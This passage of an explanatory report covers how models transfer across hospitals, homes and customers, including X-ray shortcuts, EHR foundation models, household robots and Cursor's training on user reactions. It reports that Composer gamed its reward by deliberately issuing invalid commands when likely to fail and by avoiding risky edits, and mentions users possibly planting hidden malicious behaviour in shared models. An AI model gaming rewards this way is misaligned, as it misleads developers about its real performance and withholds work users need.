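Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. Seeing it raises the probability of pneumonia from 34% to about 68% at Mount Sinai, and from 1.2% to about 5% at NIH. Predictions are therefore more accurate if they take the hospital into account. Training pushes a network towards whatever reduces its errors, and a metal marker that identifies the hospital is probably easier to learn than a faint shadow. Once the network uses the marker, it has fewer errors left to correct by learning more about lungs.

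At a third hospital, the marker is unrelated to who is ill. If all the images there look alike, the network bases every patient's probability on the wrong pneumonia rate. The probabilities are wrong, but the patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC doesn't fall. The ranking gets worse if the images vary in ways unrelated to disease, for example because two clinics use different machines. An image that resembles Mount Sinai's then ranks higher regardless of what the lungs look like.

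Even a single hospital can contain such differences. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41% compared with 33% in the emergency department. A model could raise its score by recognising which department an image came from, and then fail when the hospital moved a machine.

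To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
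| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more a patient's hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the hospitals they were trained on, but in Indiana they did worse than the balanced network. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so some of the decline there could be chance, but the gains at the training hospitals are too large to be explained that way.

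The network trained on both hospitals' images scored highest of the three in Indiana, although the first table may suggest that pooling did harm. At NIH and Mount Sinai separately, it did about as well as the networks trained there. Pooling mainly inflated the score on the two hospitals' images combined, which would have led another hospital to expect far better results than it got. A developer that pools lessons from many customers could similarly overestimate how well its agent will do for a new one if it doesn't score each customer separately.

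### Adapting a shared model of patient records

Hospitals can also adapt a shared model to their own patients. Several research groups have built such models from the codes that hospitals record for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. Each model learns to predict the next code in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. A hospital can then use the model's summary of each patient to predict particular outcomes.

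In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) took a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it at a children's hospital in Toronto and on adults at a Boston hospital. They used it to predict eight outcomes, including death in hospital, a long stay and anaemia.

| Model | Average AUC in Toronto | Average AUC in Boston |
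|---|---|---|
| Standard method, using all local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, trained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the model with further training was significantly better than the standard method. Even the unchanged model needed local examples of each outcome to turn its summaries into predictions.

The Stanford model needed 10% of the local records in Toronto and 40% in Boston to match a model of the same design trained from scratch on all the local records. Toronto had several times as many patients as Boston, so each share came to very roughly 100,000 people. After further training on local records, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled examples of an outcome to match the standard method using every available example. A hospital therefore needs to label far fewer records, but it still has to supply a large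 number of unlabelled ones.

The model also skipped any code that wasn't in its Stanford vocabulary, so it processed 51% fewer events than a local model in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston. Since it did well anyway, the codes the hospitals shared must have carried much of the useful information.

Long stays in Toronto were an exception, with the adapted model scoring 0.839 and the standard method 0.866. How long patients stay may depend more on a hospital's own practices than anaemia does. But a model of the same design trained from scratch in Toronto scored only 0.847, so the design probably caused much of the gap.

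*Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) shows how much hospital records can differ. Across six groups of patients, diagnoses per admission ranged from 5.4 to 19.1, medications from 3.2 to 13.1, and the death rate from 0.4% to 4.2%. Some of this variation must reflect how ill the patients were, and some probably reflects how thoroughly staff recorded their conditions.

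### What outside data are worth in local patients

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with 400,000 patients in all, to predict kidney injury, circulatory failure and two blood measurements. To measure the value of other hospitals' data, they examined how many of each database's own patients a model would have to be trained on to perform as well as one trained entirely on outside data.

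For five of the six main databases, the answer was roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients. The best way to use outside data also changed as local records accumulated:

- With very few local patients, a hospital should use the outside model unchanged.
- With more, it should adjust the outside model to its own patients, which is a form of partial pooling.
- With about 10,000 to 50,000, it can train on its own data alone, because the outside data no longer add anything.

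The outside data were far less useful to a Chinese children's hospital. They came mostly from adults in the United States and Europe, and for the two blood measurements they were only as useful as data from about 100 of the hospital's own patients.

Collecting more outside data helps, but slowly. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes a larger shared model trained on 650,000 hospital stays. Londschien and colleagues report that this model is as useful as data from several thousand local patients. They also cite the paper's finding that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. By that rule, matching the benefit of ten times as many local patients would take a hundred times as much outside data.

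*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (October 2026) found that an ultrasound model moved from hospital equipment to a cheap handheld probe became less accurate after further training on a handful of local images. With more images, the error fell by about 0.75 mm per doubling, but the adapted model never became more accurate than the original. The original had little room to improve, because its measurements were already about as close to an expert's tracings as those tracings were to the hospital's records.

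Londschien and colleagues also tried to stop models from relying on local regularities in the first place. Some drugs raise blood pressure, and they do so in every hospital. Doctors give these drugs to very ill patients, so taking one is also associated with a higher risk of death. The strength of that association depends on when a hospital's doctors choose to prescribe the drug, so it may not hold elsewhere. The researchers' method penalises a model if its predictions are too high on average in one database and too low in another. In its simplest form, the model minimises

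sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of (number of observations × average error²)

When γ is 1, there is no penalty. Larger values push the model towards relationships that hold in every database. With a well-chosen γ, prediction errors for one of the blood measurements often fell by 1% to 3% in databases the model hadn't seen. In some cases, this small improvement doubled the number of local patients whose data would be needed to train a model as accurate as the outside one.

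But γ was difficult to choose. Tests among the six main databases usually favoured values between 1 and 4, which were too low for the most unusual hospitals. An agent's developer would face a similar problem, since existing customers may be a poor guide to how different the next one will be.

### Newer results from hospitals

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that outside data help a hospital with few records of its own but add little once it has many. In *PULSE-ICU* (2025), a model moved to other intensive-care databases averaged an AUC of about 0.65 without local data. Training it on local data raised the AUC by 0.20 to 0.25. With 30% of the local data, it beat models trained from scratch on all of it, except on a database from more than 200 American hospitals, which may have had enough data of its own.

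*Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) moved a model that rates how ill elderly patients are to new sites. Retraining it locally raised its AUC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China. Rescaling the model's probabilities to fit local outcomes also made them more reliable across the study's sites. Rescaling is simpler than retraining and can correct a wrong starting rate, like the one in the pneumonia example, but a model that ranks patients badly needs retraining.

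*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compared local and pooled training using 122,251 intensive-care stays. The data came from three health systems, which MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* identifies as the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. Models lost substantial accuracy when they moved from one system to another. Training on all three systems' records together was only modestly better than training on all of one system's own records, and the advantage narrowed as local data accumulated. Federated learning, which leaves each patient's records where they are, did nearly as well as full pooling, so the difficulty of sharing records doesn't explain why the gain was small.

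Two studies using Stanford patient records are more favourable to outside models. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) found that a model trained elsewhere outperformed the Stanford model from Guo and colleagues' study on Stanford patients when both had only a few labelled examples. The two models also differed in design, so better training methods may have made up for the lack of local records.

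*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) tested a model at Stanford that was trained on records from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and used no Stanford data. For several conditions, including heart attacks, it matched or beat local models that had a limited number of labelled examples. But when the local models could use every labelled example, the best of them beat the NYU model on every condition.

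### A robot trained in a hundred homes

Household robots seem to need much less local data. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, tested this in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Its model receives camera images and an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink". The model chooses the next step, such as picking up a cup, and then controls the robot's arms and wheels.

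The researchers trained versions of the model with household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so those with more locations had fewer examples from each. The researchers then tested the robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed, and they earned points for each step they completed.

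Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. In a second test, robots had to pick out a named object from five and put it away. They improved steadily as the number of locations grew, and faster with familiar kinds of object, such as cups, than with kinds missing from the training data, such as a funnel. The improvement with more locations fits the earlier multi-task bound for new sites.

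Black and colleagues also trained a version on data from the test homes. It performed about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations, so for these tasks, data from many other homes was roughly as useful as local data.

But the comparison could easily have missed a small difference. Robot trials take minutes each, and the standard test used only ten per task, or 40 for each version. The hospital studies used thousands of patients, so they could detect much smaller differences.

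Performance also depended on more than the number of homes. Both the version with 104 locations and the one with data from the test homes did much worse without the earlier training on other robots and tasks. In the full π0.5 model, 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including fixed robot arms in other homes, laboratory tasks, and pictures and text from the web. Leaving out either the fixed arms or the laboratory tasks significantly reduced performance, so much of what the robots used at a new site came from other kinds of places.

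The full model also worked in three real homes that were not in its training data. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard to open. Training in more homes might help with the handles, but a stiff cabinet may be beyond the robot's strength or reach.

None of the four main tasks required the robot to know anything about the people who lived in the home. Putting a spoon in any drawer is easier than putting it in the one where the family keeps its spoons. Black and colleagues mention that a model with more memory could remember where objects are stored. A robot would have to learn those locations in each home, however many others it had seen.

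Driverless cars may be following a similar pattern. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis, says it compares its system's driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for unusual local features and refines the system where needed. It says these features are "becoming fewer with every city", which the earlier model of rare situations would predict, but it gives no figures. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Entering Boston & Sacramento* (2026) quotes the company on adapting to Boston's cobblestones, narrow alleyways, roundabouts and turnpikes. Most of these also exist in other cities, so what the cars learn in Boston could help them elsewhere.

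### Why homes can stand in for each other

Homes differ in their details, but most kitchens have a sink, drawers and a counter, and a robot can see where they are. Once it has trained in enough kitchens, it can recognise familiar things in a new arrangement and use its existing skills. It has to look around each new home, but it doesn't need training data from that home.

A patient's record shows little about the hospital that produced it. If the record contains no lactate test, the patient may not have needed one, the hospital may order the test less often than others do, or it may store the result under a code that the model skips. Data from a hundred other hospitals can show that all three happen, but not which explanation is right at this one. Similarly, one chest X-ray doesn't show how common pneumonia is among the people a hospital sends for X-rays, so the hospital has to supply this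 kind of information itself.

The need for local knowledge, though, depends more on the task than on whether the site is a home or a hospital. The ultrasound model measured something that looks much the same everywhere, and it needed no local training. A robot putting away a family's medicines would need to know things it couldn't learn from a camera on its first day.

A language-model agent may also have an advantage over the hospital models in these studies, which could learn local practices only from large numbers of records. An agent could read the hospital's coding guide or ask a nurse what a missing lactate result usually means there. A reliable answer could give the agent information that the models would need thousands of patients' records to learn.

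## Cursor's models, trained on use by many customers

An AI company can learn from its customers' work by updating the model weights that all of them share. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has done this since at least 2025 by training on programmers' reactions to its suggestions. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November.

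### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, explain how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

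0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Each update makes the model more likely to make the kinds of suggestion that earned rewards and less likely to make the kinds that lost them. The calculation works only on suggestions from the current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can make the next update. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

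The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, users now rejected about 54 suggestions for every 75 they rejected before. Learning when not to interrupt is probably useful with any programmer, although the post doesn't compare users or companies.

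### The same method for a coding agent

By March 2026, Cursor had extended the method to its coding agent, Composer. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it isn't noticeably worse than the previous one.

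In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the post doesn't say how many users or updates were involved.

Training on everyone's reactions can also teach the agent bad habits. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards. Because all customers use the same weights, mistakes like these and their corrections can both reach every customer within hours.

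### One objective for everyone

Patel observed in June 2026 that Tab's 400 million daily requests all serve the same objective of predicting which edits users will accept. He had not seen any released model learn different things for different users by updating its weights as they worked. He attributed this to the large amount of data that weight updates need. A person may be able to learn from one session, but that is too little data to improve a model.

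Cursor's users generate about 33 million Tab requests in two hours, roughly the time between updates. One programmer making 400 requests a day would need nearly 230 years to generate that many, and a company with 10,000 such programmers would need about eight days. A model for one person might need far less data because it would have less to learn. But the feedback is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues report that Composer needs large batches of it even when every user contributes.

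Tab has the same objective for every user, but it reads the user's code before making a prediction, so the same weights can follow different naming styles in different projects. The trade-off between helpful suggestions and interruptions is still the same for everyone, although one programmer might welcome a suggestion with a one in ten chance of being right and another might want only suggestions that are almost certain to be right.

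A model can learn such preferences from text in its context, but keeping that text there takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that the open model Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. A million-token record of someone's work would therefore take up about 320 gigabytes. Llama's weights hold about 0.075 bits for each token of its training data, which is 35 million times less, so Patel wants models to condense such records into their weights.

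### What had changed by the end of 2026

Patel's observation still seems to hold for Cursor. In March, Jackson and colleagues wrote that they were exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, since Cursor could train it on one organisation's interactions. The tailoring Cursor has announced since then relies on text and code instead of separate weights. In *Introducing the Agent SDK* (October 2026), Lalkaka wrote that the most useful agents suit the way a particular team works, and presented a tool for defining such agents in code. In September, ChangeRadar's price-tracking page, *Cursor*, listed shared team context and a marketplace for a company's internal rules among the features of Cursor's team plans. Cursor may have unannounced arrangements with large customers.

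Cursor took this pooling further by jointly training a larger model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI. Cursor says the training included trillions of tokens of data from real interactions between developers and agents, along with research papers and other knowledge work. The benchmarks for a later version, Grok 4.7, include legal work and clinical reasoning. Habits the model learned from programmers, such as checking its work, may therefore reach people in other professions.

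Grok 4.5 also learned local knowledge by accident. Its training data included an old copy of Cursor's own codebase, which Cursor says gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's own test of coding agents. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage was and has removed the code from the data for future models. As with the X-ray model that recognised hospitals, a developer could mistake familiarity with the codebase for general skill.

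### Separate weights, adapters and notes

Giving each customer a full set of weights would be the most flexible way to store local knowledge, but it could be very expensive to run. To generate text, chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and each read can serve many requests at once. In August 2026, Patel estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. A version used by only one person might use computing power 100 or more times less efficiently.

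DeepSeek V3's published size gives a similar figure. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so chips serving a lone user would have to read 37 billion weights per token. If the chips served 2,400 requests at once, they would read nearly all the weights, but each reading would produce 2,400 tokens.

| Requests sharing one set of weights | Billions of weights read per token | Compared with 2,400 requests |
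|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | about 130 times as many |
| 240 | 2.8 | 10 times as many |
| 2,400 | 0.28 | – |

A large company whose staff and agents keep thousands of requests running could therefore use its own weights efficiently, but a bakery couldn't. Small customers like the bakery would have the least data to train a model of their own and would also pay the most per request to run it.

An adapter avoids most of this cost because all customers still share the main weights. The usual kind, a *low-rank adapter*, adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers to a large table in the model. A large table with 8,000 rows and columns contains 64 million weights, while two tables measuring 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000 contain 256,000, or 0.4% as many. Patel's worry about running costs applies if a company needs its model to learn more than such a small adapter can hold. The earlier experiment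 with eight users' adapters suggests that personal facts fit reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about whether everything an agent would learn in years at a large company would fit.

Notes are the cheapest option, but Patel doubts they can convey skill. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone, each trying it once and leaving notes for the next. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt. This objection is reasonable for skills that are hard to put into words, but weaker for facts such as which two names on a bank statement belong to one supplier. The case studies suggest that agents can use many such lessons from notes.

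Notes are also easier to keep when the underlying model changes. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, then moved to Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, all in 2026. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so a company would probably have had to retrain its adapter after each change. It could have given its notes to the new model straight away, though the earlier coding experiments show that a guide written for one model can harm another's performance.

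### Merging what separate models learned

Patel distinguishes updating one customer's weights from merging every customer's version back into the main model, which can lose useful lessons. The simplest way to merge is to average the changes. Averaging 1,000 bookkeeping models would preserve a lesson at full strength if they had all learned it in the same way, but if only the bakery's model had learned that Marsh and Marsh Flour are one supplier, that change would shrink to a thousandth of its size.

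Averaging would also shrink a rare lesson that applies to everyone. Suppose one model in a thousand has learned how to handle an unusual tax case. Such knowledge makes pooling a million instances worthwhile, but averaging would shrink it just as it would shrink the supplier's name. The number of models that learned a lesson is a poor guide to how widely it applies. Real networks may also store the same lesson in different weights, so averaging could partly cancel out even common lessons.

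Instead of merging weights, a developer could collect sessions from many users and train one model on them, as Cursor does. The developer would still need to decide which lessons should apply to everyone. Patel also raises the risk that users could plant hidden malicious behaviour in a model that learns from all of them. Averaging might dilute one attacker's contribution, but a method that preserved rare lessons could also preserve the attack.

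### Training a model to work without its notes

Patel's suggested method for moving lessons into weights, *on-policy self-distillation*, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the record of a long session in its context, and the student doesn't. The student attempts a task, and at each token the training compares the two models' probabilities for what should come next. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

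sum over tokens of D(student's probabilities given the task and the text so far, teacher's probabilities given the session, the task and the text so far)

where D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. "On-policy" means that the text so far comes from the student's own attempt, so the student learns to handle the situations it gets itself into.

Suppose the agent must decide whether J. Marsh and Marsh Flour are the same supplier. The teacher, which has seen the month's work, gives "yes" a 95% probability, and the student gives it 30%. Training moves the student's probability towards 95%. If both can already add up the invoices, their probabilities for the sum nearly match, so training on that part of the task changes the weights little.

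This has two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning. The model gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole task, and nobody has to write an automatic test of success. Patel also prefers it to training the model to reproduce the session's text, since workers improve by retaining a few useful insights rather than memorising each day's events. But once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt may follow a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel thinks having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards could fix this.

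The method can leave out irrelevant details, but it can't separate general lessons from local ones. The model learns whatever in the session changed the teacher's predictions. A capable model has already learned most of what the textbooks cover, so the largest changes may well come from local knowledge. Learning local knowledge is useful when the weights serve one person, as in the experiment with personal adapters, but the same training on shared weights could teach every instance about Marsh Flour.

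The student's practice tasks might help separate local from transferable knowledge. If the student practised on a florist's books while the teacher still had the bakery's record, the supplier's name would rarely matter, but the habit of checking similar names might. The teacher could still wrongly treat the florist's phone bill as private, so the developer would need to check that the bakery's record improved the teacher's work for the florist. In Patel's scenario for 2027, the user's thumbs up triggers the update, but it shows only that the lessons worked for that user.

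Patel has a more speculative idea for learning from little data, which he calls *dreaming*. An agent would build a simulation of its user's work and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing model, similarly played dozens of imagined games for each step in a real one, and could probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. An agent could rehearse the bakery's month-end accounts this way, but it couldn't discover from its own simulation that the second shop's takings arrive late.

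### Whose work vendors may train on

Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, customers can keep their data out of model training with a setting called Privacy Mode. When the setting is off, Cursor may train its models on their code, prompts and actions in the editor. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded the same rule on 9 September 2026, after SpaceX took over Cursor.

Cursor's *Privacy and data* says that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. Most business customers' work is therefore probably missing from the training data. This protects their local knowledge, but it also leaves out general lessons that arise mainly in large companies, such as how to change code that many teams depend on. In terms of the earlier multi-task model, the data may come from too narrow a range of sites.

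Privacy Mode in the editor doesn't cover Grok Bot, a separate agent that can work on a cloud computer, because Grok Bot handles data differently. A company that wants to keep its lessons private therefore has to check the terms for each product. Zed, a rival editor, promises not to train on customers' code except to train its edit predictions, so even a company that otherwise avoids such training seems to find data like Tab's worth collecting.

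Customers also can't easily check what a vendor does with their data. In July, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI's own coding tool, already called Grok Build, had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes in one test for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI deleted the data, but it was unclear whether anyone had accessed it or how customers could confirm the deletion.

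### Permission to pool, or a model for one company

Under Cursor's terms, a company can refuse to share its data and still use models trained on other customers' data. Each company therefore has a reason to withhold its own, even if all of them would be better off if everyone shared. Patel predicts that AI companies will respond by subsidising customers who allow training, especially on difficult and valuable work, or by denying their best models to those who refuse. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading lab's computing already goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve its models, so the labs have a strong motive to get customers to allow training.

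Cursor's published terms do neither. But Anthropic has already required customers to accept certain data terms to use its strongest models. Axios reported that Anthropic began keeping user data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, despite agreements with several business customers not to retain any. Anthropic said this was for safety work, and keeping data is different from training on it. Still, an AI company can change its data terms when customers want its newest models.

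Other firms are betting that companies will want models of their own. Applied Compute, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers, set out to train models on individual companies' knowledge. The SERA paper made a similar case for open models fitted to one codebase. A company with its own model can keep its trade secrets and needn't worry that what the model learns will help competitors.

A model trained for a single customer would also miss the general lessons that a shared model learns from other customers, unless it was regularly retrained from a newer base model. This could be worthwhile for a large company with unusual code and enough traffic to run its own model efficiently. A small firm would probably do better with the shared model and a few pages of notes.
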